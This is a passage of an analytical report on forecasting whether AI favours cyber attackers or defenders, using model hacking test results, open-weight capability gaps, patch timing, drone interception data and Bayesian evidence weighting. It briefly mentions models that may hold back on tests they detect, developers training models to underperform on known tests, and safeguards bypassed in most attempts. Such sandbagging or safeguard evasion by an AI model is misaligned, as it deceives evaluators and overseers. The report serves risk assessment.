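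Even a small chance of detection at each step would greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If each of the 32 steps had a 2% chance of alerting someone who stopped the attack, an otherwise perfect attacker would succeed 52% of the time. At 5% it would succeed 19% of the time, and at 10% only 3%. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 remark by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models were noisy and fairly easy to detect. The higher detection rates may therefore be realistic for a company that watches its network, but they do not apply where nobody reads the alerts or the attack is over in seven minutes.

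AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later, harder test on a network with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is much better evidence about reasonably secured networks, but it compares only attacking models, so it does not show how much a defender with an equally strong model would have reduced their success.

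Scores can also overstate or understate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues note that a model may have seen the test questions in training, which inflates its score, and that outside researchers have gotten some models to show more hacking ability than the developers' own tests found. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a model with a low score may have held back.

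### How far behind are open-weight models?

One indicator is how long open-weight models take to match a new hacking ability in a closed model. This lag is the defenders' head start, because the closed model's developer can give trusted defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Anyone can download an open-weight model's published parameters, run the model privately, modify it and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

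AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI compared the two on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) tested one of the same models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found a gap at the short end of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the largest estimate, based on Epoch AI's combined index. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the newest estimate.

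| Open-weight model | Tested by | Closed model or level it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry, combined index | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |
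| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | AISI, three new networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 4–5 months |

In July, AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has now made similar jumps, and AISI judges that the gap between open and closed models in hacking has broadly held. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of four months across all abilities in early 2026, so the gap in hacking is about as wide or somewhat wider.

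The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. On exploit building, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code. The best closed models did so on about 20 of 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. A forecaster would have judged the gap nearly closed based on the first complete attack, but wide based on how reliably the models completed attacks.

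The length of defenders' head start also depends on when the count begins. Anthropic gave vetted defenders Mythos Preview on April 7. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that schedule, the head start lasted less than five months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits by itself. They report that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also quote CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

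All these figures show only when closed models had the ability that open models have now. Nobody knows yet when an open model will match GPT-6.2 Astra. *How far behind are open models?* raises this problem and also finds that the measured gap is probably somewhat too long. The first model to cross a threshold probably scored a little high by chance, and testers run more closed models than open ones. AISI also did not tune the open models for its tests, which lengthens the measured gap too.

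The number of months by which open models trail closed ones also doesn't measure the difference in ability. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a four-month gap means that closed models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as open models can, and a seven-month gap means 2.8 times as long. If it doubles every eight months, the ratios are only 1.4 and 1.8. If the doubling time shortens, open models can therefore trail by fewer months but remain just as far behind in ability.

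Whether the head start is long enough depends on how quickly organizations install fixes. Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws under attack. If installation proceeds at a steady rate, 62% of organizations would have a fix after four months and 82% after seven. Those figures assume that defenders find the flaw and publish the fix on the first day. If finding and publishing take three months of a five-month head start, only about 38% of organizations have the fix when the open model arrives.

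The gap between release dates measures when a capability becomes available, which is only loosely related to when people use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes this gap from the time people take to switch models and from the attacks and defenses they deploy. Withholding a model can also hurt defenders. The AI company Hugging Face reported that commercial models refused to analyze material from a live attack, so it used its own copy of GLM-5.2.

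Developers can also change the gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, so either the cut had limited effect or the model's hacking skill was higher to begin with. A developer could also train a model to do badly on known tests, which is a reason to trust testers who keep their tests private.

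### Prices and patches

AI companies publish the price of running their models, so part of an attacker's cost is easy to track. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28.

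As with drones, the price per attempt can mislead when success rates differ. A model that costs $50 a run and succeeds once in ten runs costs more per success than one that costs $85 a run and succeeds six times in ten. The price of the model is also a small part of the cost of many crimes, since the attacker still has to find victims, avoid arrest and collect the money. Nobody regularly publishes what defenders pay to prevent one successful attack, which is the other half of the comparison.

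Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, measured both the price and speed of building attacks with AI. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 worked backward from those fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

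Lee's test shows a weakness in the usual comparison of exploit and installation times. Most statistics start counting when the vendor releases a patch, but an attacker could begin when the code for the fix appears. A better indicator would be the share of users still unprotected when the first working exploit exists. Researchers could estimate it every few months by repeating the test on new fixes, without waiting for a real attack.

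The share of exploited flaws that are zero-days can fall even while attackers exploit more zero-days. By Google's counts, attackers exploited more zero-days per month in 2026 than in 2025, but the zero-day share fell from about 75% to 63% because attacks on already patched flaws grew faster. Taken alone, the falling share would suggest that defenders were doing better, so forecasters should also look at the number of attacks of each kind.

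### Measuring a moving contest

For air attacks, the simplest test compares growth in launches with growth in the number of weapons that get through defenses over the same period. In Russia's drone attacks, that test favored offense in 2025, when the number getting through grew much faster than launches, and defense in autumn 2026, when fewer jet-powered drones got through although launches rose. Decoys can make the share that gets through look too small, so forecasters should count strike drones separately where possible.

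A shorter countermeasure lag does not always mean that defenders are doing better, because attackers may also be finding new methods faster. If a new method of attack appears every T months and defenders take L months to counter each one, the average number of uncountered methods is L/T. With a new method every 12 months and a lag of six months, the average is 0.5, and attackers have a working method half the time. If AI lets attackers find a new method every four months but shortens the lag only to five, the average rises to 1.25 and attackers always have at least one working method, even though the lag measured from completed cycles has fallen.

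Production gives an earlier signal for weapons, because factories take time to build and companies announce their plans. If Russia kept launching jet-powered drones at the late-November rate, Ukraine would need about 9,700 interceptors a month to fire two at each, so an announced capacity of 5,000 a month would show in advance that a shortage was likely. But production capacity doesn't show whether the interceptors will work against the next type of attack. For example, Ukraine didn't have enough cheap interceptors for propeller-driven drones until the spring of 2026, and Russia switched to jets only months later. Copying a software fix is almost free, so the equivalent indicator for software is the share of machines that install updates automatically.

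### Proposed factors that are harder to measure

The eight indicators mostly track results, while *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* lists possible causes. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) treat society as a whole as the defender and ask which features of an AI system, and of the world around it, make harmful or protective uses spread. They propose six elements with two dimensions each. They left the development of measurable indicators to future work, and two years later some of the elements have one.

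| Element | Dimensions | What people can measure today |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | Breadth and depth of skills | Test scores, mostly for attack |
| Accessibility and control | Who has access and at what price; how richly users can interact with it | Access and price |
| Adaptability | How easily users can modify it; how well its skills transfer to other models | Whether the weights are public |
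| Proliferation and release | Control over distribution; reach across devices and services | Release dates and access gaps |
| Safeguards | Technical limits; monitoring and audits | How often testers get past the limits |
| Social and political context | Geopolitical stability; strength of regulation | Mainly expert judgment |

Most of these factors can favor either attack or defense. In the worked example of disinformation, a model with broad skills can write false stories for many audiences and also help detect them. Public weights let a criminal remove a filter and a defender quickly adapt a detector. A forecaster who saw access widen would expect both attack and defense to grow, but would still need data on outcomes to learn which grew faster.

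Corsi and colleagues think attackers often have a built-in advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They think this advantage grows as there is more to protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests it can shrink once defenders invest enough to cover every point. The twelve dimensions don't directly measure this investment, since they mainly describe the AI system and its political surroundings. Indicators of it, such as patching speed and interceptor production, would have to come from elsewhere.

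Bengio and colleagues pay more attention to the defender, writing that the balance depends partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards. Model access is the easiest to measure, through the access gap. Funding is harder to measure because research into finding flaws serves both sides, and budgets rarely show which side it will help. Standards can be tracked by whether they exist. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, which keeps defenders in critical sectors from adopting them, while attackers face no such obstacle. The date on which a hospital or power regulator first accepts such a check would be a useful early sign for defense, and one that is hard to fake.

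## How should forecasters weight the evidence?

An indicator is useful to a forecaster who has decided in advance which outcome it bears on and how much a given reading should change the estimate. "Will AI favor attackers?" is too vague, because two people could watch the same events for a year and still disagree about the answer. Forecasters have to break it into narrower questions that an outsider could answer using published figures.

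### Questions that an outsider could settle

Every such question needs a domain, a measure, a threshold and a date. It should also name the source that will settle it. Here are two examples:

| | Cyber question | Drone question |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Attacks on software from any vendor | Russian jet-powered attack drones against Ukraine |
| Measure | Flaws per month that attackers first exploited after publication | Share of the jets launched in a month that Ukraine stopped |
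| Threshold | An average of at least 10 | At least 90% in three consecutive months |
| Date | Calendar year 2027 | By December 31, 2027 |
| Source | Google Threat Intelligence Group's first published count | Monthly reports of Ukraine's Armed Forces |
| Starting point | 2.6 in 2025, 6.6 in January–August 2026 | 66% in October 2026 |

A yes to the cyber question would suggest that attackers are gaining an advantage over people who are slow to install fixes, though better detection could also raise the count. A yes to the drone question would mean Ukraine had probably countered the jets.

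Small differences in the wording of a forecasting question can change its answer. October totals from the Armed Forces of Ukraine imply an interception rate of 75% for all Shaheds, nine points above the rate for jet-powered Shaheds alone. It also matters whether the question counts drones that get through or targets hit. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI*, counted 722 drones that Ukraine failed to intercept in April 2026 but 595 targets hit.

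The drone threshold is 90% because Ukraine stops about that share of propeller-driven drones. Fenbert quotes Drapatyi calling the 20% of jets that still get through "a bloody awful situation" for the air defense forces. The question requires three months in a row because the interception rate in a single raid can be much higher than the monthly average, as it was in October. A forecaster should also ask how many jets get through each day. If Russia launched 400 a day and Ukraine stopped 90%, 40 would get through, about as many as in October.

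One resolved question shows how much detail this takes. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 1, 2026. RAND, an American research organization, listed the 19 countries that counted and the kinds of organization that could attribute an attack to a state. It gave examples of sufficient disruption, such as a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million, and excluded systems that defenders had shut down as a precaution.

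Even so, news reports calling the attack "AI-powered" were enough to establish that it used AI, so reporters' choice of words could have decided the question's outcome. All the conditions also had to hold at once, so an attack by criminals, like the PaperCut campaign, would not have counted however much damage it did. A "no" is therefore weak evidence that defenders are doing well.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

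Once the question is fixed, a forecaster can start from the base rate and adjust it. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* describes this method in an interview with Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy score in one of RAND's small tournaments. Matveyenko begins with historical data and then breaks the problem into parts.

The adjustment is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is

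new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A forecaster gives a 60% chance that defenders will counter a new kind of drone within five years, so the odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Then two things happen:

- The defender's factory reaches its planned output of interceptors. The forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if the drone will be countered and a 20% chance if it won't, so the ratio is 3.
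- The attacker tests a faster model. This had a 30% chance if the drone will be countered and a 60% chance if it won't, so the ratio is 0.5.

The new odds are 1.5 × 3 × 0.5 = 2.25, and the probability is 2.25 / 3.25 = 69%.

If a second newspaper reports the factory's output and the forecaster multiplies by 3 again, the odds rise to 6.75 and the probability to 87%, which is too high. Once the forecaster knows about the factory, another article about the same announcement is equally likely whether or not the drone will be countered, so its ratio is 1. An outside audit of the factory would partly duplicate the announcement. If the audit had a 90% chance of confirming the output in one case and 60% in the other, a confirmation would have a ratio of 1.5 and raise the probability to 77%.

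Sources on drones often rely on the same data. Owl Insight and Welsch, for example, both use the Ukrainian Air Force's reports. Agreement between their interception rates confirms their arithmetic but is little evidence that the Air Force counted correctly.

The starting point matters as much as the evidence. The example starts at 60%, well above the base rate of a little over 40%. If the forecast starts at 43%, the factory and the faster model together raise it to 53%, not 69%. The ratios are also guesses. If the factory's ratio were 2 instead of 3, the two pieces of evidence would cancel out and the forecast in the example would stay at 60%. Trying several plausible ratios and reporting the range is more honest than reporting 69%.

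### An order of weights

The weight of a piece of evidence is how far its likelihood ratio lies from 1. For questions about the offense-defense balance, a reasonable default order, from heaviest to lightest, is:

1. measured outcomes with a comparison group
2. repeated field data
3. capability tests
4. expert argument

Evidence deserves more weight when it includes a comparison group, because the comparison rules out other explanations. Blaster was nearly absent from Windows XP machines with the firewall on while it was still infecting other machines, which would have been very unlikely if the firewall did nothing.

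The comparison group must be good, and the Glasswing study shows how to check. The gap between the companies with Claude Mythos Preview and the Chinese companies without it could have opened because China had begun to hide its flaws. But Mosk found that the Chinese companies published more of their own flaws after the launch, which is evidence against that explanation. The study is therefore strong evidence that the model helped defenders find flaws, but weaker evidence about attacks, because the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change.

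Repeated field data come next because they record real attacks but mix many causes together. Repetition matters because single readings vary widely. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles averaged 37% in the first quarter of 2026, fell to 17% in April, and was 41% in June, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. Its rate for drones was much steadier, at 89% in April, 91.5% in May and 90.1% in June. But even a steady series describes only the method of attack in use at the time, and Russia began launching jet-powered drones in large numbers in July.

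Capability tests measure what a model can do, usually with nobody defending. Mosk cites a UK AI Security Institute result in which Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. This large jump in ability would have been about as likely whether AI ends up favoring attackers or defenders, so its likelihood ratio for the offense-defense balance is close to 1.

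Expert argument deserves the least weight because there are good arguments on both sides, such as the nine Lohn collected for each. *Deception and Detection*, published in the journal *International Security*, argues that defenders have more to gain from automation because attacks need creative deception. Someone could have written that article, or one arguing the opposite, whether AI favors attackers or defenders, so reading it should barely change a forecaster's odds.

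Experts also draw on each other. Anthropic expects that attackers may gain in the short term and defenders in the long term, and Google expects much the same. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report published by the research center GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) expect the same in the short term but call the long-term effect ambiguous. Their report cites Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model, which also favors attackers first and defenders later. Counting all of these as independent forecasts would repeat the mistake with the two newspapers.

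### Forecasting surveys and their record

Expert judgment deserves more weight when experts give numbers that someone can later score. Several exercises in 2025 and 2026 did this for AI-enabled harm:

- The AI Digest, a newsletter, asked 421 people to predict how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the results.
- RAND's question about a state cyber attack drew 67 forecasters.
- Halstead and Righetti surveyed 17 to 21 people per round between July 2025 and January 2026 about computer worms. Some were cybersecurity experts and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in past forecasting.
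- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same people repeatedly. It had 339 experts, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the round of May 19 to June 10, 2026.

| Exercise | Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest | Best score by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a test of hacking tasks (35% at the time) | 62% | 82% |
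| AI Digest | Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk level from low to medium? | 60% | Yes |
| RAND | Will a state's AI-enabled cyber attack disrupt G20 infrastructure before July 2026? | 4% (crowd estimate at the close) | No |
| Halstead and Righetti | Will a worm do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, if AI lets many hackers build top-grade exploits? | Experts 41%, superforecasters 15% | Condition not met |
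| Halstead and Righetti | When will AI give hackers that ability? | Experts 2031, superforecasters 2029 | Open, but probably too late |
| Expert panel | Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050? | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Open |
| Expert panel | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion if AI progress is slow, $70 billion if rapid | Open |

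The AI Digest's forecasters predicted most test scores well, but they underestimated the score on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 points. Epoch AI thinks some of them expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. Their forecasts of real-world effects were mixed. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualized revenue, well below the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The forecasters underestimated progress in hacking even though three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

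RAND's crowd was right, but one question can't show that it was well calibrated. A forecaster who said 15% and one who said 4% both thought no was the likely answer, and the no is only 0.96 / 0.85 = 1.13 times as probable under the 4% forecast. The fall in the crowd's estimate also means little. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2026) implies 20% in mid-January and shows 15% about a month later. At a steady monthly risk, a 20% chance over five and a half months shrinks to 4% when one month is left, without any new information. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, leaving an archive of 298 scored questions.

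Halstead and Righetti asked in much more detail about a narrow danger, the "elite exploit", which is attack code that spreads without any user action, takes control of machines remotely, and works on widely used software. The forecasts of 41% and 15% were conditional on a study at the end of 2025 finding that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build one in three months. No such study exists, so nobody can score the forecasts.

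The same respondents gave very different damage estimates depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm, without help from AI, implied expected damage of about $2.4 billion a year for experts and $1 billion for superforecasters. Asked directly about the total damage from all worms, they gave about $15 billion and $10 billion. The largest attacks should account for most of the total, so the gap is hard to justify, and Halstead and Righetti call the higher figures implausible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to framing among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring.

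The historical rate is closer to the superforecasters' baseline than to the experts'. Only one worm since 2009, NotPetya, has done about $10 billion of damage, which suggests a chance of about 6% a year. The superforecasters' answers imply a baseline of about 5%, and the experts' imply about 12%. One event is very little evidence, but the experts had even less for a rate twice as high.

The forecast dates of 2029 and 2031 went out of date within months. In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.6 had built working Firefox exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview later built 181. Halstead and Righetti now call the dates conservative, and think an open-weight model as strong as Mythos Preview and without safeguards might meet their condition. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched the newer Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, so hackers may already have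 that ability, though nobody has run the study that would show whether they do.

The expert panel's figure of 62% by 2050 covers accidents as well as attacks, so it is only loosely related to the offense-defense balance. Panelists most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyber attacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031. Together these medians imply a probability of roughly 15 to 18% by 2031.

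The panel's forecasts of cybercrime look low. Losses reported to the FBI grew from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The panel's forecast of $46 billion in 2031 would require growth of only 14% a year, and even its forecast of $70 billion under rapid AI progress would require 22%. Growth may slow, but a forecaster who expects that should explain why.

Some surveys record concern that can't be checked against an outcome in the way that Cybench scores can. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of 24 categories of AI risk, even with practical safeguards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security practitioners and found urgent concern about catastrophic risks. These results can help researchers decide what to study.

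In July 2025, after Russia launched 741 drones and missiles in one attack, analysts predicted that it might be able to routinely launch 1,000 drones per strike by the fall. The largest attack through October had 810 drones, according to Kyiv Dialogue, and Owl Insight's largest nightly count in November 2026 was 707. The analysts extended a trend in the number of drones, but the type of drone changed most over the following year.

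### Testing the order

Testing the order requires cases where two kinds of evidence disagreed before anyone knew the outcome. Two cases that meet this condition both fit the order. Baldwin's 1932 argument about bombers contradicted the field record from 1917, which turned out to be the better guide to 1940. In 2025, experts expected that AI would need four to six more years to help ordinary hackers build elite exploits, but capability tests in April 2026 showed they were wrong.

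A third case goes against this ranking. Before the PaperCut campaign, capability tests pointed toward automated attacks that had not yet appeared in the field record, so the tests were the better guide. No case has yet tested the top position in the ranking, which rests on logic. Anyone choosing such cases also already knows how they ended, so the ranking would deserve more confidence if forecasters wrote down their ratios now and scored them later.

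The PaperCut case shows when to change the order. Outcome data reflect older AI, and AI now changes faster than the data arrive. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about sixfold in a year. A year-old breach report therefore describes attackers whose tools were much weaker than today's.

The ratio for an old finding should move toward 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a finding had a ratio of 3 when it was new, because its probability was 60% if defenders are winning and 20% if they aren't. A forecaster now thinks there is only a 50% chance that it still applies. If it doesn't, its probability was 40% whether or not defenders are winning. The ratio becomes (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 1.7. A recent test in which both sides have the newest models could then deserve more weight than last year's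 field data.

Test scores cannot fully replace data on real outcomes, because someone still has to judge what a score means for real attacks, and few people know both AI and attack methods well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats as an open question whether superforecasters can estimate how much an AI ability helps with a particular step of an attack.

New kinds of weapon also call for weighting the evidence in a different order. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, warn that attempts to forecast the balance have often failed. Before the First World War, most analysts did not see that machine guns and barbed wire had already shifted it far toward defense.

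They advise separating two kinds of change, a distinction they take from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. The introduction of the dreadnought battleship was a qualitative change because it was a new form of force, while the race between Britain and Germany to build more dreadnoughts was quantitative. The effects of a new form of force are hard to forecast because armies work out the tactics by trial and error in combat. The effects of adding more of a familiar weapon are easier to forecast because they may follow a regular pattern, such as an advantage for attackers that grows and then shrinks as the numbers rise.

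Recent cases mostly support this advice. AI agents at PaperCut did more of something criminals already did, and the rise in attacks on published flaws was fairly predictable. Jet-powered drones and fiber-optic cable changed the kind of weapon, and defenders were slow to prepare for both. But a change in quantity can still come much faster than expected, as when working exploits jumped from two to 181. Forecasters can therefore rely more on field data when attackers are scaling up a known method, though they should be less sure of when a change will come than of its direction. For a new method, they have to rely more on tests and on arguments from physics, which are the most dependable kind of expert argument. For example, physics was enough to show, without field data, that a fighter could not catch a V-2.

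Garfinkel and Dafoe don't conclude that forecasting is hopeless. They think researchers should keep trying "in a scientific, humble way," without expecting confident answers.

### Why a short lag may not be safe

A forecast that defenders will counter an attack in two years is much less reassuring if the harm is irreversible, because the risk adds up for as long as the attack works. If the monthly chance of an irreversible disaster is r and the countermeasure lag is n months, the chance of at least one is

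1 − (1 − r)^n

A 1% monthly chance over a 24-month lag gives a 21% chance of at least one occurrence (1 − 0.99^24). The table shows other combinations. Its two-month row matches Britain's lag against the V-1.

| Lag | 0.1% a month | 1% a month | 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 6 months | 0.6% | 6% | 26% |
| 12 months | 1.2% | 11% | 46% |
| 24 months | 2.4% | 21% | 71% |
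| 60 months | 5.8% | 45% | 95% |

The monthly chances are assumptions, but 1% is not extreme for a serious attack. Halstead and Righetti count two worms since 2009 that did at least $1 billion of damage, a rate of about 13% a year, or a little over 1% a month. The world recovered from both, so they are not evidence that an attack nobody could recover from would be as frequent.

In practice, the monthly chance changes as defenders make progress. If it falls from 1% to 0.5% halfway through a 24-month lag, the total chance over the lag is 17% instead of 21%. Early partial measures can therefore be very useful even if they don't counter the attack.

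Harm can also occur before any defense is in place. WannaCry stopped spreading after seven hours because its creators had accidentally included a kill switch. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could plausibly have done about $100 billion of damage. Against worms like these, a defense that lagged by a month would be no better than one that lagged by a year.

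For irreversible harm, the most useful forecast is the chance that disaster comes before the countermeasure. Suppose defenders have the invented 69% chance of countering the drone within five years, with the same chance of success each month, and that until they succeed there is a 1% monthly chance of irreversible disaster. The chance that disaster comes first within those five years is then about 28%.
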